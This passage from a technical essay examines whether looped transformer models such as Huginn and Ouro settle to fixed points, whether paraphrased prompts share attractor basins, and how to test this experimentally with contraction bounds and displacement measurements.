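*Solve the Loop* (2026) proves that if a loop contracts near a fixed point with contraction factor L, the distance to that point after T iterations is at most Lᵀ times the starting distance. With L = 0.9, up to 66 percent of the distance could remain after four iterations. Ouro's drift suggests that its trained block does not meet this contraction assumption, at least from its usual starting states.

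### Different starts and related prompts

A model can reach the same final state from different starting states without bringing related inputs closer together. For example, repeatedly applying the rule F(s, x) = 0.5s + x, where s is the state and x is the fixed input, leads to 2x from any starting state, so the rule is path independent. But the inputs 1 and 1.1 lead to 2 and 2.2, which are twice as far apart as the inputs.

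The argument behind the collage theorem gives a general limit. Suppose F shrinks the distance between two states by at least a factor c, with c below 1, and that changing the embedded prompt by a distance δ changes F's output by at most bδ. The two end states are then at most

bδ / (1 − c)

apart. In the example, b is 1, c is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, so the limit is 0.2, which is the actual distance. Related prompts therefore have nearby end states if their embeddings are already close, but the loop can still spread them out. The bound also gets looser as c approaches 1.

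Geiping and colleagues and Anil and colleagues ran the same input from different starting states, while Blayney and colleagues mainly tested whether states settle. None of them compared the end states of paraphrases or translations. In the closest result, simple classifiers trained on Huginn's hidden states got much better at picking correct answers over about the first ten iterations, then levelled off. This shows that the loop makes useful distinctions easier for a classifier to detect, which is a form of separation, but not that it draws related prompts together.

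It is also hard to say that related prompts share a basin in a model like Huginn, because the prompt is part of the update and each prompt therefore defines its own map. If the model is path independent, each map has one attractor, which the state reaches from any starting point. Two paraphrases could have nearly identical attractors, but the injected input sorts the prompts by meaning, so several basins aren't needed.

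The attractor claim instead describes one map for all prompts, with each prompt supplying only the starting state. Related prompts would start in the same basin and end at the same attractor. Ouro, the model that fails to settle, has this design. If such a model did settle, every prompt in a basin would end in the same state, and the model could no longer tell those prompts apart. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that such networks can express only a countable set of outputs at their fixed points, and that reaching those points weakens the training signal.

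### What carries over to ordinary transformers

Looped models show that transformer layers can have fixed points that states reach from different starting points. Retrofitted Llama is the most relevant case because it began as an ordinary model, Llama 3.2 1B, and its looped layers still spread attention much as they did in the original. But the model was trained further as a loop, with the prompt fed back in, so the fact that it settles does not show that the original layers had fixed points.

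We also can't infer much about whether a model settles from how closely its attention resembles the ordinary model's. Huginn, which settles, resembles the ordinary model least, while Ouro, which drifts, resembles it moderately. Nor can the results on looped models fill a gap left by the clustering theorems that assume shared weights, because those theorems describe loops without an injected prompt.

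Studies of ordinary transformers, like studies of looped models, need to separate the effect of the current state from the effect of the prompt. Feeding the prompt back into a loop can restore a displaced state, much as attention to the undisturbed prompt can in an ordinary transformer. Experimenters can vary the state and the prompt independently in a loop, and can approximate this in an ordinary model by replacing hidden states partway through a run.

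### Testing related prompts in a loop

A test of the attractor claim could use paraphrases A and B and an unrelated prompt C, all with the same number of tokens so that their state arrays have the same shape. The experimenter would run each prompt from random starts, from the end states of the other prompts, and from starts chosen by an optimizer. To check that a state has settled, the experimenter can apply the block once more and measure how much the whole array changes, then double the number of iterations and check that the array is still the same. Orbits need a different comparison because two runs can reach the same cycle at different phases. For example, if one run alternates 1, 3, 1, 3 and the other 3, 1, 3, 1, the distance between them stays at 2 even though both have reached the same attractor.

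The next step is to displace each settled state by several distances in several directions. In each direction, the largest displacement from which the model returns to that state is an estimate of how far the basin extends.

To compare prompts, the experimenter would start the loop from A's end state, once with prompt B and once with prompt C. If the paraphrases A and B have nearly the same attractor, the state should hardly move with B but move far with C. If it moves just as far with B, the loop keeps the paraphrases distinct, even if each is stable on its own.

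Even a small movement could come from the embedding layers rather than the loop. The experimenter should therefore divide the distance between the end states of A and B by the distance between their embedded prompts, on a common scale, and do the same for A and C. If the loop draws paraphrases together, the ratio for A and B should be below 1 and lower than the ratio for A and C. Repeating the measurements on a loop with random weights would provide a baseline.
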